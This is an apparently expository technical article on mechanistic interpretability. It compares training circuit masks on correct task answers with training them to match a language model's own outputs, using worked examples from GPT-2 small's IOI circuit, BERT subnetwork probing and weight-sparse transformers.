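# Training objectives for circuit masks: matching the model versus solving the task

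## Circuits, masks and the two choices in a training objective

A circuit mask is a set of on/off switches over the parts of a trained neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the computation inside such networks, train masks to find the small portion of a language model behind one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Training changes only the switches and leaves the network's weights frozen. Researchers can score the remaining parts against the correct answers or against the full model's outputs, including its mistakes, and the two scores can lead to different parts being kept. They must also decide what value replaces each part they switch off.

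### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then applies a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. None of these components overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If $y_0$ is the embedding and $f_i$ is the $i$-th component, its output is

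$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the components upstream of it. At the end, the model converts the total into one raw score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Since every input is a sum, a researcher can change one term in it and leave the others alone. This makes it possible to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge from $j$ to $i$ is the term $y_j$ in the input of component $i$. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has been the field's standard test model, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. It has about 32,000 edges if one counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

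A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced by hand a circuit containing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Edges specify a circuit more precisely than nodes, because a head may matter to one later component but not to others. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a search algorithm that removes edges one at a time. For one arithmetic task, it kept only 68 edges.

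The behaviour is formally defined only by a dataset of prompts and answers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a procedure that returns a single circuit per dataset rests on an unstated assumption that a single mechanism handles the whole dataset. If the model handles different prompts in different ways, the usual workflow cannot reveal this.

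### The recurring tasks

Researchers who work on masks reuse a few small tasks because the right answer is clear and people had already studied most of them by hand.

| Task | Prompt | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | "John" |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any two digits above 32 |
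| Induction | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" | "ley" |
| Docstring | a Python function with arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, whose documentation has so far described state and size | "shape" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" | "he" |

The induction task is the most general of them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it, so that a sequence A, B, …, A continues with B. Conmy and colleagues studied this task in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. The docstring task also comes from an attention-only model, with four layers, and the other three tasks come from GPT-2 small.

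Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced the Greater-Than task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* and scored it by probability difference, the total probability on valid years minus the total on invalid years. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%. On IOI, it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of prompts.

### From switches to something trainable

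Let $z_j$ be the switch on part $j$, and let $r_j$ be the value that replaces the part's output when the switch is off. The rest of the model then receives

$$z_j\,y_j + (1 - z_j)\,r_j$$

in place of $y_j$. At $z_j = 1$ the part works as usual, and at $z_j = 0$ only the replacement gets through. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put one such switch on every edge. An older variant multiplies the weights themselves by the mask, which amounts to fixing the replacement at zero.

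Searching over strictly on/off switches is infeasible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone allow $2^{144}$ masks, more than $10^{43}$, and a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Researchers therefore let each switch take values between 0 and 1 during training and round at the end. Bhaskar and colleagues round at a threshold such as 0.5. Rounding matters because a switch stuck at 0.4 blends the original and the replacement, which doesn't correspond to any subset of the model.

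The usual relaxation is the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) devised in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* for pruning networks. Each switch has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. At every training step, the method draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a temperature. It then stretches $s$ from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, about half the draws land exactly on 0 or 1. The rest fall in between, and only these give $\log\alpha$ a nonzero gradient.

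This construction also gives a measure of circuit size that training can reduce. The number of non-zero switches (the $L_0$ norm of the mask) is a count and has no gradient, but the probability that a given hard concrete switch is non-zero has a simple formula that is smooth in $\log\alpha$. The sum of these probabilities is the expected size of the circuit. A penalty on this sum counts each open switch equally, however far open it is, so it favours closing switches completely over turning all of them down a little.

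### The general objective

Put together, almost every method of this kind minimises some version of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\ell\big(t(x),\, f_z(x; r)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0 .$$

Here $f_z(x; r)$ is the masked model's output on prompt $x$ with replacement $r$ for the missing parts, $t(x)$ is the target, $\ell$ is a loss that compares the two, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily circuit size is penalized. Bhaskar and colleagues choose a target sparsity and adjust the penalty weight during training to steer towards it, which is another form of the same trade-off between loss and size.

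$\lambda$ controls how small the circuit becomes, and smaller circuits are less accurate. In *IBCircuit* (2026), which uses its own penalty on irrelevant information, a heavier penalty produced circuits whose outputs were further from the full model's after the same number of training steps. Conmy and colleagues trained masks with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250 to trace the whole trade-off between size and accuracy. What gets called "the" circuit for a task therefore depends on the choice of $\lambda$, though the choices of $t$ and $r$ are more fundamental.

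The first choice is the target, $t(x)$. If $t(x)$ is the correct answer, the natural loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that answer. If $t(x)$ is the full model's output, the natural loss is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero only when they are the same. These two losses can differ greatly. For example, suppose that on the IOI prompt the full model gives "John" a probability of 0.5, "Mary" 0.1, and everything else, treated as a single outcome, 0.4. A masked model gives "John" 0.8, "Mary" 0.1, and everything else 0.1.

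- Cross-entropy: $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ for the masked model, against $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ for the full one.
- KL divergence from the full model to the masked one: $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.32$.
- Logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one: $\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 2.08$, against $\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 1.61$.

By cross-entropy the masked model has improved on the original. By KL divergence it has drifted away from it.

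Logit difference is a common score for IOI, docstrings and pronouns, but it depends only on the logits of two tokens. A second masked model that gives "John" a probability of 0.05, "Mary" 0.01 and everything else 0.94 has the same logit difference as the full model, 1.61, but its KL divergence is 1.04. So a circuit can recover most of the logit difference without reproducing the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues report that their IOI circuit reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt that circuit edge by edge and ran it on prompts from a single template. They measured a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and a KL divergence of 0.44.

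The other choice is what to replace a part's activation with, a step called ablation. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation over many prompts, its activation on an altered prompt (counterfactual ablation), or a constant trained to do as little damage as possible (optimal ablation). The altered prompt keeps the form of the original but changes the feature that matters. For Greater-Than, the start year becomes 1701. For IOI, three unrelated names replace the original two, and for pronouns, "That person" replaces "Dave".

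Crossing the targets with the replacements gives a grid. Each cell states what a low loss would mean.

| Replacement | Target: the correct answer (task objective) | Target: the full model's outputs (matching objective) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Right answers with the other parts deleted | The model's own predictions with the other parts deleted |
| Average | Right answers when the other parts carry only what prompts have in common | The model's own predictions under that condition |
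| Altered prompt | Right answers while the other parts carry information from a different prompt | The model's own predictions despite that information |
| Trained constant | Right answers with the other parts held at their most helpful fixed value | The model's own predictions with the other parts held there |

Subnetwork probing, from *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), belongs in the top left cell because it uses labels as the target and zeros as the replacement. Conmy and colleagues changed both the target and the replacement when they adapted it to find circuits. Their main version is in the right-hand column with altered prompts, as is Edge Pruning.

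Researchers have not settled on one objective. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still trains its masks on labels. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) combines both objectives in a loss that is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the full model plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the cross-entropy on the right answer. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the hard concrete formula.) Evaluation is similarly split. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the MIB benchmark has one score for whether circuits include the components that help performance and another for whether they favor the correct answer as strongly as the full model does.

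### Three claims about a circuit

When a circuit scores well after training, we might draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is task sufficiency, which means that the circuit alone gives correct answers under a stated ablation. Output faithfulness means that the circuit alone, under a stated ablation, gives the same outputs as the full model. Use means that the model depends on the circuit's parts in its ordinary run, with nothing ablated, and that they play the same role there as in the circuit.

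Papers in this literature define "faithfulness" differently. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the circuit's logit difference is similar to the model's, while *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses it to mean that performance on the task is unchanged. Bhaskar and colleagues use it to mean that the circuit retains the model's outputs, which is output faithfulness.

A circuit can answer correctly without matching the model's outputs, as research on GPT-2 small shows. Wang and colleagues found two heads, which they call Negative Name Mover Heads, that lower the correct name's logit. Removing their direct contribution raises the logit difference, so a circuit without them can look better at IOI than the full model. Wang and colleagues also found that when they added a sentence mentioning the correct name a second time, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of prompts.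 A circuit that chose the correct name in all of those prompts would misrepresent the model even though it solved the task.

There is a different reason why a circuit that matches the model's outputs may not be one the model uses. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which two identical, separate sub-circuits feed an OR operation. Either one alone reproduces the model's behaviour, but deleting it from the full model changes nothing because the other still works. A circuit that includes only one of them lacks completeness, which requires including everything that contributes. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, which copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began doing the copying, which they do not normally do. Masking also disables parts of the model,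 so a mask that dropped the Name Movers and kept these backup heads might track the full model's outputs quite well, even though the backups do little of the copying in the intact model.

Evidence that the model uses a circuit has to come from other experiments. Hanna and colleagues fed the original prompt through their Greater-Than circuit and the 1701 prompt through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favoured invalid years. Zheng and colleagues also evaluate their circuit by removing it. Masking it out cut GPT-2's accuracy at completing three-letter acronyms by 97.5%, compared with 54.67% for the best competing method.

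A large drop is only partial evidence, though, because some parts are needed for nearly any task. GPT-2 small's first MLP is probably one of them, since Wang and colleagues found it was the only MLP whose removal on its own spoiled IOI. A large drop also doesn't show what the parts do. To find that out, Hanna and colleagues translated each component's output into scores over the vocabulary, and found that the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of years above the start year.

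## Training a mask to solve the task

A task objective trains the mask on correct answers alone. The masked model reads a prompt $x$ and gives the correct answer $y$ a probability $p_z(y \mid x)$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\ln p_z(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0 .$$

Training a mask to solve the task uses the general objective with the label as the target and cross-entropy as the loss. This objective doesn't use the full model's outputs, so training pushes the masked model towards the right answer even on prompts the full model gets wrong. It also pushes the masked model to be more confident on prompts the full model gets right with low confidence.

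### Which tokens the loss covers

The formula doesn't specify which tokens the correct one is compared with. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) used two versions. For prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", Drori computed the loss over the whole vocabulary. For "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", Drori kept only the logits of "him" and "her", converted them to probabilities and computed the cross-entropy from those. A third option is to skip probabilities and maximize the logit difference directly.

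Let $\ell_y$ and $\ell_w$ be the masked model's logits for the right and the wrong candidate, and let $\Delta = \ell_y - \ell_w$. The three losses are

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\ln\frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}, \qquad L_{\text{two}} = \ln\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad L_{\text{diff}} = -\Delta,$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The table applies them to the three distributions from the earlier IOI example.

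| | "John" | "Mary" | Everything else | $L_{\text{full}}$ | $L_{\text{two}}$ | $L_{\text{diff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.18 | −1.61 |
| Overconfident masked model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −2.08 |
| Masked model that favours neither name | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 3.00 | 0.18 | −1.61 |

Full-vocabulary cross-entropy rules out the last model, but it constrains only the probability of the correct token. If "John" is correct and gets 0.8, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.2 goes to "Mary", "the" or anything else.

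Two-token cross-entropy can't distinguish the last model from the full one. One reason to accept this limitation is that the two-token loss isolates the choice between the pronouns. After "alex hugged", many continuations make sense, and a full-vocabulary loss favours keeping whatever parts predict that a pronoun comes next.

Maximising the logit difference has the same gap and another, because $-\Delta$ has no lower bound. Two-token cross-entropy flattens out once the circuit is clearly right, so most of the gradient comes from prompts it still gets wrong. With $-\Delta$, each extra unit of logit difference lowers the loss by the same amount, even on prompts the circuit already gets right. Suppose one circuit has differences of 8 and −2 on two prompts and another has 3 on both. Both average 3, although the first circuit gets one prompt wrong. Their average two-token cross-entropy losses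 are 1.06 for the first circuit and 0.05 for the second.

### Subnetwork probing

The task objective entered this literature through probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal representations to predict some property of the text, such as each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, they conclude that the model encodes the property. But a classifier with enough parameters can learn the task on its own, while a very simple one can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

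Cao and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing parts of the model where an ordinary probe adds new ones. They worked with BERT, an encoder that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained a mask over its weights, setting the masked weights to zero. Since BERT doesn't output parts of speech, they still needed a classification head on top, which for tagging was a single linear layer. They trained the head and the mask together. The loss for the mask is

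$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_u\Big[L\big(f(x;\,\phi * z(u,\theta)),\,y\big)\Big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma\Big(\theta_i - \beta\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the labelled dataset, $\phi$ denotes the $d$ frozen weights, and $z(u,\theta)$ is the hard concrete mask. Each $\theta_i$ corresponds to $\log\alpha$, and the stretched interval runs from $\gamma = -0.1$ to $\zeta = 1.1$. The second term is the average probability that a switch is non-zero. For example, that probability is 0.77 at $\theta_i = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Cao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it linearly over the next half and then held it constant, so that they found a working subnetwork before shrinking it.

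They tested three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on grammatically, and how) and named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations). They compared the mask with an ordinary probe, an MLP with one hidden layer between BERT and the same kind of head. The full-size MLP adds about 1.2 million real-valued parameters, while the mask has about 55,000 switches, one per neuron.

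As a control, they ran both methods on two versions of BERT with weights reset to random values. In one, they reset the encoder layers but kept the pretrained word embeddings; in the other, they reset everything. A good probe should score high on the pretrained model and low on these two.

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
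| | MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing (labelled attachment score) | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entity recognition (F1) | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The subnetwork does better than the MLP on the pretrained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also describe it as worse at learning on its own, but the evidence for that is mixed. On named entity recognition, its score falls by 57 points when everything is reset, while the MLP's falls by 32. On tagging, however, the subnetwork scores slightly higher than the MLP on both reset models. Its tagging score of 87.53 with the pretrained embeddings kept is less alarming than it looks, because a word's identity often determines its part of speech. Even so, it scores 71.53 with nothing pretrained, so a trained mask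 and head can do a fair amount of the task without using what the model learned.

A second test limited how much the probe could learn. The BERT encoder used in the experiment has 72 weight matrices, and at the coarsest setting each matrix gets a single on/off switch. With only 72 bits, the subnetwork probe was still highly accurate on tagging and parsing, whereas the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. It's hard to see how 72 on/off choices could contain a parser, so this test gives better evidence than the reset models did that the ability was already in BERT.

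The weights that the masks kept were spread evenly across the layers of the reset encoder but concentrated in particular layers of pretrained BERT. Those for tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier at each layer.

BERT does not normally tag parts of speech, so the mask had no model output to match, and correct labels were the natural target. Finding a subnetwork that tags well shows that BERT's weights contain a fairly simple way to get from text to tags. The experiment did not test whether BERT uses it when predicting missing words, the task it was trained on.

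### From probes to circuits

A task like IOI is different, because GPT-2 small already completes the sentence and the researcher usually wants to know how. Conmy and colleagues therefore switched to a KL target when they adapted subnetwork probing to circuits. Other researchers kept the labels, in some cases because they had no alternative.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences. In one vision task, three of the images show a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network might detect "inside" and "touching" separately, or it might compare each image with a template of the whole arrangement. To find out which, Lepori and colleagues looked for a part of the network that detects "inside" and ignores contact. They trained a mask over the frozen weights, again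 setting removed weights to zero, using new labels that depended only on "inside". The full network's outputs would have been the wrong target because it had learned to treat an image without contact as breaking the rule.

Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification instead of the hard concrete distribution. Each switch is $\sigma(\beta s)$ for a trainable $s$, and $\beta$ grows during training until the sigmoid is almost a step. The subnetwork did significantly better on examples that depend on its own condition than on examples that depend on the other one in all 16 combinations of network type, rule and condition. Deleting the subnetwork from the full network hurt its own condition significantly more than the other in only 8 of the 16, even though they had chosen the mask settings partly by how large this difference was on validation data. They trained three networks for each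 task, so some of the non-significant results may be noise. Still, a subnetwork that could handle its own condition was much easier to find than one whose removal selectively damaged performance on that condition. They list it as a limitation that their method needs ablations and control models before anyone can interpret the result, and their own controls include masks trained on random networks.

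*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* reports a wider gap between containing a solution and using it. Kumon and Yanaka trained a small transformer from scratch on two tasks, translating English into Japanese and converting English sentences into logical forms. During training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model got 47.0% of these right in translation and 55.3% in the logical-form task. Kumon and Yanaka then trained a weight mask on labelled sentences of the new kind, and the resulting subnetworks scored 91.4% and 91.2% on other sentences of that kind.

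When the phrases modified subjects instead, the full model scored almost zero on both tasks, while the subnetworks reached 57.0% in translation and 12.4% on the other task. So on many sentences the masked model is right and the full model is wrong, which means that the subnetwork's computation on those sentences doesn't determine the full model's output. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the trained model implements an algorithm for the new sentences. They rely on the earlier finding that a mask learns little by itself, but the strongest support for that finding came from masks with as few as 72 switches. Kumon and Yanaka's masks have one switch per weight and keep roughly half to 70% of the weights in most layers, which gives the mask much more room to learn.

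Researchers have also applied masks to units that are easier to interpret than weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features, or latents, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places four sparse autoencoders in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart, and trains a mask over their latents. The mask replaces each masked latent with its average at that position in the prompt. One circuit found this way recovers 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 latents.

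The hybrid loss uses the logit difference, as a task objective might, but trains the circuit to match the full model's value instead of maximizing it. This removes the incentive to exceed the model's value but leaves the probabilities of all other tokens unconstrained. According to the project's write-up, such a mask might still select latents that help with the task but that the model doesn't use. In a check on a 55-latent circuit for subject–verb agreement, removing random sets of 14 of its latents mostly degraded the circuit and the full model by similar amounts. Removing all 55 from the full model brought its logit difference to zero.

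### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

The most prominent recent use of a pure task objective is in OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small language models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand non-zero. They expected each behaviour in such a model to depend on a few parts and connections. To measure this, they wrote 20 tasks with two candidate answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that does each task.

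The nodes are much smaller units than attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a dimension of the residual stream.

1. Each node gets a trainable number between −1 and 1. In the forward pass the node is fully on if the number is positive and fully off otherwise, so the circuit never contains a half-open switch. In the backward pass, the slope of a sigmoid stands in for the step's missing gradient.
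2. A node that is off takes its average activation over the pretraining data. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position.
3. Training minimises the task cross-entropy plus a small constant times $k$, the number of nodes that are on.
4. After training, a bisection search finds the $k$ at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15.
5. Because the resulting circuits are often badly calibrated, a short optimisation fits a scale and a shift to the final logits.

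An automated search over the settings repeats the pruning 256 times for every pair of model and task.

A cross-entropy of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$ on the correct token. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the other 0.14 is on the wrong candidate alone or spread over the rest of the vocabulary, which affects how much the final rescaling of the logits can lower the loss. If only the two candidates count, a loss of 0.15 requires a logit difference of about 1.8. A circuit with a difference of only 0.2 on every prompt could reach that loss if the fitted scale multiplied its logits by nine. It would then match the model's preference between the two tokens but not its confidence. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rescaling is principled in general.

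Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has opposite signs for single and double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Few circuits in language models are this easy to read, but Gao and colleagues chose the ones they studied closely because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand.

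They also report that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which setting a supposedly irrelevant node to any value it takes on other inputs must not hurt performance. They defend replacing nodes' values with averages partly by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than help it.

### Why train on answers

Researchers most readily argue for the method on the grounds that it needs no paired prompts. For IOI, it is easy to write an altered prompt that changes only the names, but for most behaviours it isn't. Pairs can also hide part of a circuit. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. If activations from the other prompt replace the missing parts, the nodes that carry the name look unnecessary,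 since the replacement already contains it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores this way but found the circuits unsatisfying. These are reasons to replace missing parts with average activations instead of activations from an altered prompt, and a researcher can also use averages with a matching objective, which doesn't even need labels.

The circuits also tend to be small because the loss only trains them to answer correctly. They can leave out every component that makes the model less confident in the right answer or causes errors, such as GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads on IOI. Small circuits are easier for a person to read, but these are small partly because they omit things the model does.

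A fixed target loss also lets researchers compare different models. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse models need fewer parts than dense ones to do the same job. If they had trained each circuit to match its own model, the circuits would have been doing slightly different jobs.

Training a mask to solve the task is best justified for questions about capability, such as whether BERT's weights encode grammar, or whether a network that fails on new sentences could handle them with some of its parts removed. A loss that rewards copying the full model doesn't help answer either question, and in the second case it would reward copying the failures.

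### What a low loss licenses

A low loss from a task-trained mask supports only the first of several premises needed to make a claim about the model.

1. **The masked model answers correctly on new prompts, with a stated replacement for everything outside the circuit.** This is task sufficiency, and held-out data can establish it directly. It holds for that replacement and that kind of prompt.
2. **Correct answers on these prompts require the task the researcher has in mind.** In Lepori and colleagues' grammar data, the subject is always the second word. A subnetwork that checks whether the second word is singular does as well as one that identifies the subject. They acknowledge this, and it does no harm to their argument because they make no claim about how the subnetwork does its job.
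3. **The search found the solution and didn't build it.** Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask over a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, let it perform new tasks. The same technique can therefore teach as well as reveal. Controls on reset models and limits on the number of switches address this premise.

If all three premises hold, a researcher can say that the trained network contains a subnetwork capable of the task. To conclude that the model does the task this way, the researcher needs a fourth premise, that the model uses this circuit when it runs without the mask. The loss doesn't test this premise, because every training step runs only the masked model.

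A circuit's small size doesn't establish the fourth premise. When there are few possible masks, finding a handful of parts that solve the task is some evidence that the model uses them for it. But with one switch per neuron, Cao and colleagues' search already covered $2^{55{,}296}$ masks, and in a space that large, finding such a circuit is much less surprising. The inference also fails for Kumon and Yanaka's translation model, which contains a subnetwork with 91% accuracy but itself gets more than half of the same kind of sentences wrong.

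Better support comes from using the circuit to predict how the unmasked model will behave. The Gemma circuit for looking up names in a Python dictionary relies on latents that respond to any repeated word. The model should therefore miss the error when the name it looks up as a key appears in the dictionary only as a value. In that test, Gemma gave 66% probability to the beginning of a number and only 8% to the error message. Gao and colleagues found that their circuit for matching brackets averages a signal over the whole context, which implies that a long list should dilute it. The unpruned model did fail to close nested lists correctly when they were long enough. However, both predictions concern particular circuits, and Drori's replication of the pruning procedure found others that misrepresent the model.

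## Training a mask to reproduce the model's outputs

A matching objective scores the masked model against the full model's own predictions. Let $p_M(v \mid x)$ be the probability that the full model gives to token $v$ after prompt $x$, and let $p_z(v \mid x)$ be the probability that the masked model gives to it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_z) = \sum_v p_M(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_M(v \mid x)}{p_z(v \mid x)} .$$

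The full model runs once on each prompt to produce the target, so the researcher doesn't need labels. The loss usually sums over the whole vocabulary, so unlike the task loss, it constrains how the masked model divides probability among the wrong tokens.

Splitting the logarithm shows how close this is to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_z) = -\sum_v p_M(v \mid x)\,\ln p_z(v \mid x) \;-\; H(p_M).$$

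The last term, the entropy of the full model's prediction, doesn't depend on the mask, so minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising cross-entropy with the full model's probabilities as the target instead of a single correct token. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used this simplification to train masks on a transformer that edits strings, for instance by reversing them. They used the model's outputs as the target even though they had the correct output for every string.

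Mondorf and colleagues write the divergence in the opposite order, from the masked model to the full one. The simplification is then not exact, because the masked model's own entropy enters the formula. The order also changes which errors are penalized most. The usual order penalizes the masked model most for giving almost no probability to a token that the full model gives substantial probability, while the reverse order penalizes it most for giving substantial probability to a token that the full model gives almost none.

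### The full model as the optimum

With every switch on, the masked model is the full model, so the KL divergence is zero, its minimum. From there, turning switches off can reduce the training loss only by reducing the size penalty. However, a subnetwork can have a lower task loss than the full model.

For either objective, the derivative of the loss with respect to the masked model's logit for token $v$ is $p_z(v) - t(v)$, where $t(v)$ is the target probability of that token. When all the switches are on, this derivative is zero for every token under the matching objective. Under the task objective, the derivative for the right answer $y$ is then $p_M(y) - 1$, which is negative unless the model already gives $y$ a probability of 1. Even with $\lambda = 0$, training could therefore lower the task loss by switching off any part of the model that lowers the right answer's logit.

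Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and all other outputs, treated as one outcome, a probability of 0.30. Circuit A drops a component that lowers the right answer's logit, while circuit B keeps it.

| | Probability of the right answer | Task loss | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.324 |
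| Circuit B | 0.72 | 0.329 | 0.001 |

For circuit A, the divergence is $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.95} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} = 0.324$. The task objective selects A, which is more accurate than the full model. The matching objective selects B unless the size penalty is too large. If A has one fewer open switch than B, both objectives select A when $\lambda$ is above 0.323, because A's smaller size then outweighs its worse match.

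The two objectives nearly coincide when the model is confident and correct. Task loss can't go below zero, so a circuit's task loss can be at most $-\ln p_M(y)$ lower than the full model's. That limit is 0.357 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70, but only 0.001 when it gives 0.999. If the model gives 0.999 and the circuit gives 0.95, the circuit has a task loss of 0.051 and a KL divergence of 0.046. As $p_M(y)$ approaches 1, the KL divergence approaches the task loss. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this agreement, because a model can rank the right answer first on every prompt while giving it only half the probability. On prompts where the model is confidently wrong, lowering the KL divergence generally raises the task loss.

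### Negative heads

The two Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, are real examples of the kind of component that circuit A drops. They lower the correct name's logit on IOI. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain what these heads do on ordinary text and how this can improve predictions, although they don't know why models form them. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, a head of this kind attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", this makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. On IOI, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so the same behaviour suppresses it.

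This account fits an earlier observation by Wang and colleagues. When they knocked out the Name Mover Heads, which copy the correct name to the output, the negative heads had less copying to suppress and did less harm, and the one in layer 10 even began to help.

Training a mask only on IOI answers favours dropping the negative heads, since the prompts contain no cases where suppression helps. When Conmy and colleagues optimised circuits for logit difference, some of the small circuits reached differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. ACDC, their edge-by-edge search, did not find the negative heads at any threshold when it used logit difference.

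KL divergence did slightly better, but ACDC still found the negative heads only when Conmy and colleagues set a very low threshold for removing an edge. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges to several heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. At 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all from that circuit and none of them negative.

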